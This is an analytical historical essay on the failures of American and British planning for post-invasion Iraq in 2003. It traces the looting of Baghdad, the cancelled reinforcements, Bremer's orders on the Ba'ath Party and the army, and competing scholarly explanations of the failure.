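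By mid-February, some of the planners had concluded that "the campaign would produce conditions at odds with meeting the strategic objectives". The invasion was designed to break every means by which the regime controlled Iraq. If it succeeded, nobody would control the country for a time, and the planners thought the war's aims would be in most danger then. Terrorists might enter, crime would rise, members of the old regime might act, and the weapons the war was supposed to secure might disappear. Franks had worried that victory might come too soon, but Peterson's team saw that even a victory on schedule would destroy the institutions that Phase IV relied on.

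They recommended planning how to control the borders, identifying the sites that needed immediate protection, and setting aside enough resources to restore control quickly. RAND takes much of this from a paper that Peterson wrote afterwards, but it also interviewed other CFLCC officials. Peterson had reason to stress his own foresight in the paper. The planners never fully agreed on how serious the danger was.

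McKiernan heard the assessment in February and kept the combat plan, for good reasons. The Iraqi army was the greatest immediate threat to his soldiers, and American officials feared that Saddam would draw them into a long battle for Baghdad or use chemical weapons. McKiernan did not have enough troops to fight that battle and also position units for Phase IV. He had not chosen the size of the force, and according to Fitzgerald he "really felt strongly" that it was inadequate. If he had held back brigades to guard ministries and the attack had then stalled, he would have lost lives and perhaps the war. He decided to take the risk early in Phase IV instead of during combat, as most generals probably would have.

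What happened after the February briefing is harder to defend. Only Franks and Rumsfeld could have provided more troops, but some of what the red team wanted, such as a list of the sites to protect first, mostly needed staff time. Nobody on the staff was willing to argue again for moving combat units. The warning also seems to have made little impression on the troops' commanders. Lieutenant General William Wallace, who led V Corps, later said he did not think that any of them "either could have or did anticipate the total collapse of this regime", although planners at the headquarters directly above his had anticipated it two months before it happened.

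### ECLIPSE II and the count of troops

The red team persuaded McKiernan to order a second plan, covering what would follow Cobra II. The planners called it ECLIPSE II, after the Allied plan for occupying Germany in 1945. They had revised it 15 times by the middle of March and issued the final draft for comment on 12 April, three days after Baghdad fell. The plan was more useful than that date suggests, because they had shared each draft with V Corps, whose staff planned alongside them.

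The bigger weakness was in its assumptions. Like CENTCOM's plan, it relied on Iraqi officials to "continue to run local and regional essential services". It also assumed that the coalition could keep order through proclamations and the existing legal system. These assumptions came from Cobra II, and RAND found that the planners never formally challenged them. Strangely, the staff expected the regime's means of control to collapse but its police to keep working. The planners often discussed a possible insurgency, but they did not believe it would affect any of the options they were considering.

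They also had to work out how many troops the plan needed, which armies do by comparing tasks with units. Suppose a city has 60 sites to guard, each needing one company of soldiers, and the commander has 20 companies. A planner who starts with the sites will report that the force is 40 companies short, while one who starts with the companies will assign three sites to each and report that every site has a guard. The second method is useful once a war has begun and no more troops are coming, but it can never reveal a shortage because it always gives the number of troops available as the number needed.

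CFLCC's planners used the second method, counting the brigades that would be in Iraq and spreading them across the country. An official told RAND that nobody had worked out what the force would need if numbers were unlimited. The planners also assumed that the local police would be effective, which made each brigade's share of the work look smaller than it was. Task Force IV had started from the tasks and arrived at its 90 battalions. Its briefing to CFLCC on 21 February set out the units it wanted in each sector, but by then Hawkins's staff had little influence in Kuwait.

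Fisher had tried to make the same point to Pentagon officials in plainer terms. He asked whether they wanted the soldiers on the streets, on the oil pipelines, handing out food, or guarding banks. When they said the borders needed better security, he told them that Iraq's border was longer than the US-Mexico border and asked how many divisions securing it would take.

### Relief for a crisis that did not come

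Planning for hunger and refugees went much better. Officials from Rumsfeld's office, CENTCOM and the Joint Staff began it in the summer of 2002, and USAID, the State Department and the NSC staff soon joined them. They expected a war to displace up to two million more people and disrupt the rations most Iraqis depended on. They stored water, medicine, blankets and shelter materials for a million people in the region, along with three million daily food rations. USAID assembled the largest disaster response team in its history, with more than 60 experts. Cleveland authorised up to $200 million for the UN's World Food Program to survey roads and position trucks and supplies.

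The relief planners also influenced the fighting in Phase III, which people responsible for the aftermath rarely did. They asked charities and international agencies to identify hospitals, water plants, warehouses and cultural sites, and gave them a telephone number and a website for adding places to the list of sites aircraft must not hit. Some organisations refused to help officially, for fear of seeming to support the war, but passed on the information privately. RAND found no major case of American forces hitting a humanitarian facility by mistake.

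Few Iraqis fled, and the food system was working fully again by June. RAND credits the accuracy of the bombing and the speed of the campaign. Saddam also helped by handing out three months of rations in advance instead of the usual one. The emergency that the stockpiles and the response team were meant for never came, so nobody knows how well they would have worked. But RAND rejects the criticism that the planners prepared for the wrong thing, because a famine or a mass flight of refugees was a real possibility and would have been catastrophic without supplies in place.

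SIGIR says this effort got much further than the others because the possible disasters were easy to define and because Bush had supported the work from the beginning, so planners could call on any part of the government and on international agencies. Relief also had permanent organisations behind it. USAID's disaster office did this work all over the world and could make grants outside the normal contracting rules. Reconstruction required new contracts, and USAID awarded the largest, worth $680 million, to the engineering company Bechtel eight days after Baghdad fell.

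Politics also favoured planning for relief. Feeding people did not commit the United States to governing them, and it answered critics who predicted a humanitarian disaster. In October Bush had not wanted visible preparations for a post-war Iraq, but *White House Agency Discusses Plan for Humanitarian Assistance to Iraq* (2003) describes a public briefing on 24 February at which ORHA officials presented their relief plans. Reconstruction had much less support. Some USAID officials privately expected rebuilding to cost $90 billion over three to five years, but they could not interest their superiors in a programme of that size. Chris Milligan, who was helping to set the agency's targets, once had four hours to decide how many miles of road it would repair, and went to the USAID library to make an estimate. SIGIR concludes that the government planned for the worst case in relief but for the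 best case when it came to reconstruction.

American charities asked in the autumn of 2002 for an exemption from sanctions so they could start work inside Iraq. Officials promised a decision by December but never made one. Relief planners relied on the military to keep the country safe enough for aid workers, and RAND says none of them expected serious security problems. USAID's disaster response team was used to working in places where it could move freely, and it was slow to enter Iraq when the war ended.

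## From the fall of Baghdad to the insurgency, April 2003 onwards

The first major looting of the war happened at the port of Umm Qasr, a week before Baghdad fell. A USAID team visited on 27 March and found the port in poor but working order. SIGIR reports that by 2 April more than 200 local people had carried off generators, conveyor belts, desks and a forklift truck. Coalition soldiers said they did not have enough troops to stop them.

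Order then also broke down in Baghdad and most other large cities. CENTCOM had counted on Iraqi soldiers and policemen to keep order, but most of them went home. According to RAND, the coalition had prepared to hold 50,000 prisoners of war at Umm Qasr but captured only 6,200. In Mosul, the troops and police fled on 11 April, and 31 people died on the first day of unrest.

### The looting of Baghdad

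American troops in Baghdad were too few to replace the police and had no orders to do so. SIGIR puts the force at about 25,000, while press reports collected by RAND give 12,000 in April and 25,000 by mid-May. McKiernan said that even 25,000 could not control a city of six million. He also had orders to keep sending troops north to search for weapons of mass destruction. Many of the soldiers in Baghdad were tank crews who had no heavy body armour for patrolling on foot, because nobody had expected them to keep the peace.

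McKiernan considered martial law, with orders to shoot looters on sight, but rejected it because many of the looters were women and children. His soldiers had no instructions for anything between shooting looters and watching them. Petraeus, then a major general commanding the 101st Airborne Division, told reporters that his men were "not going to stand between a crowd and a bunch of mattresses". In Washington, Rumsfeld described the disorder as "untidiness" that would soon pass. McKiernan did not issue a proclamation against looting until 1 May, three weeks after the city fell.

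Laith Kubba, an exile who had advised the Future of Iraq Project, thought a radio announcement might have helped. He said Iraqis were used to coups and knew to wait for a broadcast ordering utility workers back to their posts and putting everyone else under curfew. Nobody made such an announcement for days, although the project's jurists had recommended one much like it.

In *Untouchable Ministries*, Fisk named eight ministries that mobs had wrecked and burned by 14 April while American troops guarded two others. RAND, citing Garner, puts the final count at 17 of the 23 ministry headquarters. Looters pulled the wiring and plumbing out of the walls before setting the buildings on fire. Organised gangs followed. One broke through the rear wall of a compound that American soldiers were nominally guarding and used a crane to remove machinery for making Scud missiles.

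There is no reliable total for the damage. SIGIR says only that it ran to billions of dollars. An estimate of $12 billion circulated in the CPA, according to SIGIR's *Hard Lessons Endnotes*, but CPA officials had an interest in a high figure because it made their inheritance look worse. Some of the individual losses are better documented:

- **Oil:** looting caused $943 million of damage over ten weeks, about two-thirds of all the damage to the industry that the coalition had to repair.
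- **Banks:** thieves took about $400 million in foreign currency, a US Treasury official said in Dawn's *$400m stolen from banks* (2003).
- **The National Museum:** about 15,000 objects disappeared, far fewer than the 170,000 in early reports, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Looting Iraq*. The staff had already hidden 8,366 others, as the University of Sydney's *Iraq museum looting* (2018) records.

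Guarded sites did much better. A company of marines protected the Oil Ministry, which reopened on 2 May. Special forces seized the Hadithah Dam and the northern oil fields because planners had identified them in advance and assigned troops to them. A Shi'a militia guarded 11 of Baghdad's 33 hospitals, and all 11 survived intact, while looters stripped other, unguarded hospitals. At the Basra refinery, 30 engineers kept looters out by blocking the gates with heavy machinery. Much of the looting was opportunistic, and a small guard was often enough to stop it. But Baghdad had hundreds of buildings worth guarding, and CFLCC had not finished a list of which to protect first.

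The looting ruined the plan for the aftermath in two ways. Garner's ministry teams needed offices, records and staff, but after the looting his people were walking around Baghdad asking strangers whether they knew anyone who had worked for the government. Looters also took thousands of tons of munitions from army depots that Iraqi soldiers were supposed to guard. According to SIGIR, some of this material undoubtedly went into roadside bombs later.

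### The halt to reinforcements

CENTCOM had expected a longer war, with two more army divisions in Iraq by its end. When Baghdad fell, the 4th Infantry Division was still unloading in Kuwait and the 1st Cavalry Division was on its way. This was the "catastrophic success" that Franks had warned of in August 2002. The obvious response was to speed up the reinforcements.

On 21 April, Rumsfeld took Franks's advice and cancelled the deployment of 50,000 more combat troops, and the 1st Cavalry Division turned round en route. He also ordered the 3rd Infantry Division to leave as soon as the 1st Armored Division arrived, so the exchange added no troops. McKiernan's staff were dumbfounded, since senior Pentagon officials had just confirmed in two video conferences that the forces would keep coming. Garner phoned Rumsfeld to say that Iraq probably needed more troops.

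Franks had told Bush to expect the force to keep growing after the fighting. Iraq now had no government, army or working police force, but he still ordered much of the invasion force to leave by the end of July and expected fewer than 30,000 American troops to remain by 1 August. He also moved the campaign into the second stage of Phase IV when the CPA was set up, although RAND notes that the conditions for this in CENTCOM's own plan, especially on security, had not been fully met.

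A quick withdrawal had made sense under the planners' 2002 assumptions. By 21 April anyone in Baghdad could see those assumptions were wrong, but CENTCOM kept to the timetable based on them. The departing units included army engineers who could have started repairs. Abizaid stopped the withdrawal on 11 July, three days after he replaced Franks.

### From a quick handover to an occupation

Garner reached Baghdad on the day Rumsfeld cancelled the reinforcements. He asked for guards at 30 places in the city, but Wallace, whose V Corps was there, could supply only some of the guards. ORHA's staff were not supposed to leave their buildings without an escort, so some were stranded at the ministries they had come to revive.

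Three days later, according to RAND, Rumsfeld called Garner to say that Bremer would be taking over. RAND's date is based partly on an interview Garner gave in July 2003. SIGIR, which relied on interviews from 2006 and later, puts the call on Garner's first night in Baghdad. Garner had always known that somebody with a diplomatic or political background would follow him, but he had not expected it so soon. Cheney's chief of staff had first approached Bremer in early April, before ORHA left Kuwait.

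Garner kept trying to form an Iraqi government. On 28 April more than 200 Iraqi leaders met in Baghdad and agreed to create an interim government at their next meeting, four weeks later. But Bush was changing his mind, and on 6 May he told Bremer over lunch to take the time needed to get it right. Bremer had been a career diplomat, but he had never served in the Middle East or worked on rebuilding a country after a war.

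Bremer's first regulation, on 16 May, gave him "all executive, legislative and judicial authority" that he needed to govern Iraq. This ended the plan Bush had approved on 10 March for a quick handover. The change had some logic, because the ministries an interim government would have run were in ruins, and Washington had never agreed who should be in it. But it astonished Iraqi politicians who had been negotiating with Garner. Ali Allawi, a former exile who later became a minister, wrote that many Iraqis were "completely flabbergasted".

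The military learned of the new policy slowly. From mid-May until Abizaid's order in July, CENTCOM was still preparing to leave Iraq while the CPA was preparing to govern it for as long as necessary.

### What Bush approved in March and what Bremer ordered in May

Within days of his arrival, Bremer issued two more orders, CPA Order Number 1 on the Ba'ath Party (16 May) and Order Number 2 on the armed forces (23 May). Bush had approved guidance on both subjects in March, prepared by the NSC staff.

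| Subject | Guidance of March 2003 | Orders of May 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would lose a public post | About 25,000 full members of the party | Everyone in the top four party ranks, and any full member in the top three layers of management of a public institution |
| How officials would decide | By vetting each person; membership alone was not enough for removal | By rank or post, with exceptions and waivers |
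| The regular army | Units would stay in their garrisons and help with reconstruction; three to five divisions would form the core of a new army | Dissolved, along with the Ministry of Defence |
| The Republican Guard | Disarmed and dismantled | Dissolved |

The March guidance and Order 1 covered surprisingly similar numbers of people. American intelligence estimated that removing the top four ranks would affect about 20,000 people, 1 per cent of the party's members and fewer than the NSC staff had proposed. The dismissal procedure changed more. Under the guidance, party members had to show why they should stay, but they would get a hearing before losing their jobs. Order 1 dismissed them first and left them to seek an exception. Its second rule also applied to hospital and university managers whose party rank was too low for the first.

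Garner and the CIA's station chief in Baghdad asked Bremer to soften the order, but he replied that he had his instructions. Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez, who took command of coalition forces that summer, later wrote that the order "eliminated the entire government and civic capacity of the nation". He exaggerated, since looters had already destroyed much of that capacity, but the order did remove many of the people who knew how to restore it. Many Shi'a and Kurds thought a strong purge was essential to keep the Ba'athists from returning, while some Sunnis saw it as an attack on them.

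The CPA then lost control of how Iraqis applied the policy. It handed the work to an Iraqi council that had too little money, authority and supervision. In November 2003 a new commission took over, with Chalabi as its first chairman. The estimate of 20,000 therefore does not reliably show how many people eventually lost their jobs.

Order 2 departed much further from the guidance. The NSC staff had warned that demobilising the army at once would put hundreds of thousands of men on the street. RAND estimates that roughly 350,000 men lost their posts, while SIGIR, which includes the air force, navy, Republican Guard and other forces, puts the number at about 500,000. Conscripts could receive a small termination payment, but officers ranked colonel or above would get neither the payment nor a pension.

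### Who made the decisions

Powell learned of Order 2 at an NSC meeting on 22 May, the day before Bremer issued it. He asked Rice what had happened, and she said they had to support Bremer. Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Powell that he had not known about it either.

Bremer did not make this decision alone, however. Walter Slocombe, his adviser on national security, drafted the order in consultation with Rumsfeld's office and sent it to senior military leaders, including Pace's superior. Bremer also told Bush, in a letter that reached him on 22 May, that he would follow the purge of the party with "an even more robust measure" against the military. Bush sent a warm reply the next day, according to a news report republished by Middle East Transparent. The letter gave Bush notice of the plan, but only in a passing phrase the day before the order took effect,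 which hardly amounts to asking him for a decision.

All the officials whom RAND asked said that both policies were decided in Washington before Bremer left. Pfiffner, in *US Blunders in Iraq*, concludes that Cheney was the most likely decision-maker. A later reconstruction, republished by Middle East Transparent, draws on memoirs, archives and interviews with a dozen former senior officials. It finds that mid-level Pentagon officials drafted both orders, but that Order 1, on the Baath Party, came out of Rumsfeld's office, while the final version of Order 2, on the army, took shape in Iraq. This account is more convincing than one that names a single author, because it explains how Bremer could have had instructions on the party when the NSC did not yet know what was planned for the army. Feith later admitted that the Pentagon should have discussed Order 2 with senior officials elsewhere,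 though he still thought it was right.

### Whether there was an army left to disband

In *How I Didn't Dismantle Iraq's Army*, Bremer (2007) argues that the army "had simply dissolved" by the time Baghdad fell. As evidence he cites Abizaid, who told officials in Washington on 17 April that no organised Iraqi units remained. He opens the article by quoting a Future of Iraq Project report, which said the future army could not be an extension of Saddam's. In *What Bremer Got Right in Iraq* (2007), he adds that the army had consisted of about 315,000 draftees, almost all Shi'a, under some 80,000 largely Sunni officers who brutalised them. The draftees had deserted and looted their own bases, so recalled soldiers would have had nowhere to live. Slocombe said much the same, and both men point out that Shi'a and Kurdish leaders objected to bringing back Saddam's army.

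The evidence mostly supports Bremer here. There were few prisoners, and even RAND says that so many soldiers had gone home that a formal programme to disarm and resettle them had become unworkable. The March guidance had called for units to stay in their garrisons, but the garrisons were now empty.

But the Iraqi soldiers who had gone home could have been called back. American leaflets had urged them not to fight and promised no reprisals if they laid down their arms, and some said they had gone home because they thought Bush had told them to. Several American commanders believed these men were waiting for instructions, and brigade commanders in every region had begun to rebuild Iraqi units through the units' old officers. Some former soldiers had already started registering for emergency payments when Bremer issued the order to disband the army.

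About three-quarters of the first recruits to the new Iraqi army had served in the old one, which suggests that recalling at least some of its soldiers was practical. But the new army was much smaller. Slocombe and Bremer planned for 40,000 soldiers, with the first division ready in the autumn of 2004. The first battalion, of about 700 men, graduated in the autumn of 2003. For most of the first year, Iraq had almost no army of its own to fight the insurgents.

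The CPA also handled pay badly. Soldiers had not been paid since February, and protests spread within days of the order. In Mosul, Iraqi police shot a demonstrator dead, and the riots that followed wounded 18 of Petraeus's men. Petraeus told Slocombe that leaving soldiers without a livelihood had put American lives at risk, according to a press report summarised by OODA Loop (2004). In June the CPA announced monthly payments of $50 to $150 for professional soldiers and officers, and a single payment of $40 for conscripts, after which the protests stopped. If the CPA had announced the payments on the day it dissolved the army, it could have avoided much of this trouble without keeping any units.

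### From looting to insurgency

Some resistance began before either order. During the invasion, fighters in civilian clothes ambushed American columns in southern towns. In the first week of April, Abizaid, who spoke Arabic and was following the Arab media, told Garner, "We're going to have a guerrilla war on our hands". American troops killed 18 people at a protest west of Baghdad after some in the crowd opened fire.

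Attacks seemed isolated in May but became more frequent in June. By July, insurgents around Fallujah had moved from light arms to rockets, homemade bombs and mortars, which take training to use. In August, suicide bombers struck the Jordanian embassy and the United Nations headquarters in Baghdad, where they killed the UN's envoy, Sergio Vieira de Mello, and more than 20 others. Ten days later, a car bomb in Najaf killed at least 85 people, including a leading Shi'a cleric. By the end of the year, insurgents were attacking police stations every week. In April 2004, the coalition was fighting Sunni insurgents in Fallujah and a Shi'a militia, the Mahdi Army, at the same time.

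In July 2003, two months after the order to dissolve the army, Petraeus said the dissolution had created "tens of thousands, if not hundreds of thousands, of additional enemies". He was describing resentment, and the number who took up arms must have been far smaller. Attacks grew worse after payments to former soldiers began, and by January 2004 about 280,000 people were receiving them regularly. Lack of pay, the usual explanation, therefore can't alone explain why former soldiers fought. Loss of rank and national humiliation, which the payments did nothing to address, are better explanations, especially for Sunni officers.

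The Mahdi Army is harder to attribute to the orders, because its members were Shi'a and many Shi'a had wanted the Ba'athists gone. The looting may have mattered more to them. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, Iraqis who watched Baghdad burn concluded that the Americans were either too weak to stop it or wicked enough to want it. The slow return of electricity added to their anger. Average output had fallen from 4,075 megawatts before the war to 711 in mid-April, and looters and saboteurs had brought down nearly 1,000 transmission towers.

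Byman (2008), in *An Autopsy of the Iraq Debacle*, concludes that too few troops, poor planning, the dissolution of the army and an overly aggressive purge greatly worsened problems that Iraq already had. Those problems were severe, and Rathmell (2005), in *Planning post-conflict reconstruction in Iraq*, describes a country where force had long been the main tool of politics. Byman's judgement fits the evidence better than the claim that Bremer's orders created the insurgency. The orders gave the insurgency recruits and grievances, and the looted depots gave it explosives. None of this evidence measures how much each contributed, and there is no comparison case in which the occupation went ahead without them.

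### The cost to 2011

SIGIR counts 139 American troops and 7,413 Iraqi civilians killed in the invasion phase. By the time the last American forces left in December 2011, nearly 4,500 American service members had died. Counts based mainly on press and official reports put violent deaths among Iraqi civilians at more than 100,000, but they miss unreported deaths. Household surveys are also meant to include people who died because hospitals, water supplies and other services had failed. They have produced estimates of around half a million deaths, with very wide margins of error.

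On 23 April 2003 Natsios, the head of USAID, said on television that rebuilding Iraq would cost American taxpayers $1.7 billion. The United States eventually spent about $60 billion, according to *Learning From Iraq*, SIGIR's final account of the programme. POGO's *SIGIR Says at Least $8 Billion Lost in Iraq* (2013) reports that at least $8 billion was lost to fraud, waste and abuse. Congress provided roughly $800 billion for the whole war up to 2011, a figure that excludes most of the later cost of caring for veterans. Some of the war's deaths and some of this spending would have followed from any invasion, however well the government had prepared for the aftermath.

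## How researchers and inquiries have explained the failure since 2004

RAND finished its research in September 2004, about three months after the CPA dissolved, and scholars have offered explanations ever since. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 1*, in which four specialists look back on the war from the 2020s, still asks why the post-war planning was "so inept".

A general lack of ability among Bush's advisers is the simplest explanation, but it can't account for why they planned so badly for the aftermath of the invasion, because the same people planned the defeat of the Iraqi army well. They also had unusually long experience. *Learning From Our Defeat*, a review essay from The Scholar's Stage, quotes Dov Zakheim, the Pentagon's chief financial officer under Rumsfeld, who remembered career officials saying how good it was "to have adults in charge again". It also quotes Kenneth Adelman,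 who had predicted in 2002 that the invasion would be a "cakewalk". Adelman had presumed that this was the most competent national security team since Truman's, but by 2006 he ranked it among the least competent.

### Assumptions with no alternative plan

RAND's researchers put much of the blame on optimism. *Mission Not Accomplished* (Bensahel, 2006) lists a dysfunctional process for coordinating departments, overly optimistic assumptions, and a lack of plans in case those assumptions proved wrong. A shortage of civilians then left soldiers in charge of much of the reconstruction, and soldiers and civilians often coordinated poorly.

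Every war plan needs assumptions, but each one removes a task from the plan. Once CENTCOM's planners assumed that Iraq's police would stay at work, they no longer had to find replacements. Planners usually guard against a failed assumption by preparing a second plan, but nobody wrote one for the police.

The evidence for this explanation is good, because the planners wrote down their assumptions before the war. But the publications that argue for it are less independent than they look. Bensahel led the RAND study, and Andrew Rathmell was one of her co-authors. Rathmell also wrote *Planning post-conflict reconstruction in Iraq*, in which he thanks Bremer for comments on a draft. He argues there that the coalition had plans, and that critics should question how good they were rather than whether they existed.

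Better confirmation comes from Britain. The Iraq Inquiry, an official investigation under the retired civil servant Sir John Chilcot, examined British policy from 2001 to 2009 and reported in July 2016. Its report is often called the Chilcot report. Introducing it, Chilcot (2016), in *Statement by Sir John Chilcot*, noted that Britain had not taken part in the invasion and full-scale occupation of a sovereign state since the Second World War. The inquiry found that British policy depended on five assumptions about the aftermath:

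- The United States would lead the immediate effort effectively.
- Conditions would soon allow British troops to withdraw.
- After a short American-led occupation with UN authority, the UN would administer Iraq and provide a framework for rebuilding it.
- UN authority would bring substantial help from other countries.
- Reconstruction and the transfer of power to Iraqis would take place in safety.

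When the invasion began, Britain had not persuaded the United States to accept a UN resolution on how to administer Iraq, and there were signs that the UN did not want the job. Officials had warned that failure to persuade the Americans might draw Britain into "a huge commitment of UK resources". The government still prepared nothing for that possibility and planned to reduce its force substantially within four months. The Chilcot inquiry called the planning "wholly inadequate", in a passage quoted by the Institute for Government's *Chilcot report system under strain*.

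Both governments therefore made the same kind of mistake, the British partly because they relied on the Americans. But this explanation comes close to restating the failure rather than explaining it. The planners were not optimistic in general. They prepared for chemical attacks, a long battle for Baghdad and two million displaced people, none of which happened. The explanation doesn't show why they wrote alternative plans for those dangers but not for the disappearance of the police.

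### Blair's appeal to hindsight

One possible reply is that nobody could have known the aftermath would be harder than the invasion. Tony Blair, prime minister from 1997 to 2007, told the Iraq Inquiry in a written statement in 2011 that in hindsight the military campaign had been relatively easy and the aftermath hard. "At the time, of course, we could not know that", he wrote, explaining why the campaign had been a prime focus throughout.

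The Iraq Inquiry rejected this. It answered that Blair's conclusions "did not require the benefit of hindsight", and listed warnings he had received before the war. These are some of them:

| Date | Who gave the warning | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September 2002 | Sir Christopher Meyer, ambassador in Washington | Iraq would probably make pacifying Afghanistan "look like child's play" |
| 26 September 2002 | Jonathan Powell, one of Blair's closest advisers | Someone had to stop "a terrible bloodletting of revenge after Saddam goes" |
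| 19 November 2002 | The office of Geoff Hoon, the defence secretary | A badly handled aftermath could make the intervention a "net failure" |
| 13 December 2002 | Planners at the Ministry of Defence | The post-conflict phase would be "strategically decisive" |
| 24 February 2003 | The embassy in Washington, after Garner's February meeting | American planning was "at a very rudimentary stage" |

British intelligence had identified tensions inside Iraq, Iranian influence, regional instability and al-Qaeda activity as major risks, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Chilcot's Verdict on the Iraq War*.

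The inquiry had seven years of events to guide its search for warnings, but its best evidence that the risks were recognised in advance is what Blair himself said two months before the occupation began. On 15 January 2003 he told Britain's military chiefs that "the 'Issue' was aftermath" and that the coalition had to prevent anarchy. Nine days later he told Bush that the biggest risk was Iraqis fighting each other, and that a delay would give time for more coherent plans.

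Defence-in-Depth's *Chilcot the lessons of Iraq vs the reality of interventions* (2016), a post on a blog by British defence academics, raised a more serious objection within weeks of the Chilcot report. It argues that destroying a regime releases so many tribes, militias, gangs and foreign fighters that no government could debate all the possible results beforehand, which would mean Chilcot was asking ministers to plan for something unknowable.

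Few people predicted the form the insurgency took, but that does not excuse the British government, which had identified the risk of disorder and made no preparations for it. The Chilcot inquiry mostly criticised procedure, and its criticism did not depend on anyone having forecast events accurately. It named five occasions, from July 2002 to March 2003, when ministers should have considered the risks and other options, and found no sign of formal analysis on any of them. Blair asked good questions and raised his worries with Bush, but he never made a satisfactory plan a condition of British participation, or asked whether the lack of one was reason enough to reconsider the terms of Britain's involvement.

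### An aftermath without an owner

Many historians point to the division between soldiers and civilians. Each relied on the other to establish order, and the NSC did not settle whose job it was. In such an arrangement, each side can plan sensibly for its own part and still leave the most important job undone, because each assumes the other is responsible for it.

British records show this happening almost step by step. Until April 2003, three ministers shared responsibility for post-war planning: Jack Straw at the Foreign Office, Hoon at the Ministry of Defence, and Clare Short at the Department for International Development. The Foreign Office was used to negotiating and had never prepared to rebuild a country. Short's department worked on poverty, usually through international bodies, and was reluctant to plan beyond immediate relief. The government set up coordinating groups in September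 2002 and February 2003, but neither had the authority to impose a single plan. Departments did not always share their most important papers with each other.

Officials raised the need to prepare for the worst case three times in March 2003. Defence officials wrote to Hoon on 6 March, Lieutenant General John Reith wrote to the military chiefs on 21 March, and the Treasury advised the chancellor, Gordon Brown, on 24 March. The Iraq Inquiry says that "no action ensued", and it found no evidence that anyone took responsibility for analysing the problem or reducing the risk.

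The result was much the same in Basra as in Baghdad. British intelligence had warned of lawlessness, and Reith had told the chiefs that the troops had no instructions for dealing with it. The order of 18 March authorising the operation still contained none. When looting began, Brigadier Graham Binns, whose brigade had taken the city, had to make up his own policy. He decided that the best way to stop the looting was to reach the point "where there was nothing left to loot".

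In May several British generals wanted to send a brigade to Baghdad to help retrain the police and get them back on patrol. The chiefs of staff decided against it on 21 May because they thought the Americans would do the work, not because they thought it was unnecessary.

This is strong evidence for the explanation because Britain had no equivalent of the feud between Rumsfeld's Pentagon and Powell's State Department. Three British departments pursuing what the inquiry calls complementary objectives still left the gap open. Personal hostility made the American case worse, but the failure could happen without it.

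Unclear ownership only partly explains the failure. In January 2003 Bush gave the aftermath to the Pentagon, and for the next two months nobody there took on the job of policing Iraq, even after Garner's meeting had exposed the gap. The Pentagon was formally responsible but did not want to do the job. Part of the reason, according to Fish, is that the American military regards Phase III as its main business and designs most of its training and equipment for conventional combat. The government could also settle disputes between departments when it cared about the result, as when the Executive Steering Group spent months getting access to foreign bases and airspace for the invasion. If a question stays unsettled for a year despite repeated warnings, the people at the top probably did not consider it urgent.

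### The risk of planning in the open

The administration had a diplomatic reason to delay preparing to govern Iraq. Bush was telling the United Nations that Saddam could still avoid war by disarming, and visible preparations could have lost Bush votes on the Security Council and given Saddam less reason to cooperate.

Hadley's explanation to Feith is the most direct evidence for this, and the timing supports it, since work on a post-war office resumed only when Bush told the NSC that war was inevitable. British ministers had the same worry. According to the Iraq Inquiry, when people learned early in 2002 that the government was preparing a paper on weapons of mass destruction, they took it as groundwork for a decision to attack Iraq. By late August, Blair felt that the two governments had been "outed" as having chosen war when they had not. A plan for occupying Baghdad would have caused more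 trouble than the weapons paper did.

But diplomacy can explain only a delay of about three months in setting up one office. It does not explain why CENTCOM, which was planning in secret, assigned the planning for Phase IV, the period after major combat, to two majors. Nor does it explain why, after Baghdad fell and there was no diplomacy left to protect, Rumsfeld cancelled reinforcements.

### The price of an honest estimate

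If Fallows was right that detailed planning for the aftermath weakened the case for a war of choice, officials also had a reason not to find out what the war and occupation would cost.

Freedman (2025), a historian who sat on the British inquiry, describes a similar pressure in wars generally. The advantages of a short war are so obvious that nobody can make a case for knowingly starting a long one. Even admitting that a war might drag on can suggest doubt about one's own army. He adds that armed forces may lack the resources to prepare for a long war. He recommends that strategists set realistic political aims and stay flexible about how to reach them, rather than prepare for wars of indefinite length.

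Much of what officials did in 2002 and 2003 fits this explanation, including Wolfowitz's refusal to give Congress a cost estimate and Warrick's removal from ORHA. In Britain, Straw told Blair in July 2002 that someone should analyse whether the benefits of military action outweighed the risk of long and costly nation-building. The Iraq Inquiry found that ministers and senior officials never commissioned a systematic evaluation of the options.

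It is hard to show that officials avoided the estimates for this reason. If they were concealing what they knew, their private remarks should have been gloomier than their public ones, but Rumsfeld was just as dismissive of the cost of rebuilding when he spoke to Garner in private. He seems to have believed his own side's argument, or at least to have had no intention of paying. Perhaps the need to sell the war shaped what officials allowed themselves to believe, which would make the political and psychological explanations hard to separate. Blair does not fit easily either. He told a parliamentary committee in January 2003 that nobody should start such a war without being prepared to "work in the aftermath", so he was willing to mention the burden in public, even though he didn't prepare for it.

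### Goals for the distant future, steps for the near future

The most ambitious explanation comes from the political scientist Aaron Rapport, who borrowed it from psychology. According to construal level theory, which Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope set out in the 1990s, people think about actions that seem distant abstractly, in terms of why they would do them, and about near ones concretely, in terms of how. Someone who agrees in January to give a lecture in December thinks about the subject and the honour of being asked, but a week beforehand thinks about slides and train times. Things can also seem distant because they are far away in space, involve people unlike oneself, or seem unlikely to happen.

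According to the theory, people ask whether an action is feasible when it is close, but give more weight to whether it is desirable when it is distant. They will therefore commit to distant projects whose difficulties would have put them off if the work had begun the next day.

Rapport (2012), in *The Long and Short of It*, argues that leaders think of a war as a sequence, with the aims that justify it at the end. When they consider the last steps, the attraction of the goal grows in their minds relative to the difficulty of reaching it, so they underestimate the costs and risks. The theory predicts that the same person will be careful about combat and optimistic about what follows. Rapport found this pattern in the assessments of most senior policymakers in the Bush administration, especially Bush and Rumsfeld.

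He used the pattern to test other explanations, including the difficulty of predicting the future, the disadvantage of diverting resources from combat, institutional biases, and friction between soldiers and civilians. He considers them all plausible but insufficient, because they do not explain what the leaders believed. This is a good argument. A shortage of planners can explain why a president knows little about the aftermath, but that president could just as well be frightened as hopeful. If the future had simply been hard to predict, some of the mistakes should have been too pessimistic.

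Details of the planning also fit the theory. Franks's staff gave Phase III a length in days but represented Phase IV with a broken arrow leading to a democracy. When Blair described his vision for Iraq to Parliament on 18 March 2003, nobody had assessed whether it was achievable. Defence-in-Depth points out that the people planning the invasion and the response to the expected humanitarian crisis did not share the optimism about Iraq's political future. Hunger and flight would have begun during the fighting, so the theory correctly predicts that officials would treat them as practical problems. But relief also had money, experienced organisations and the president's support, so this example does not isolate the effect of distance.

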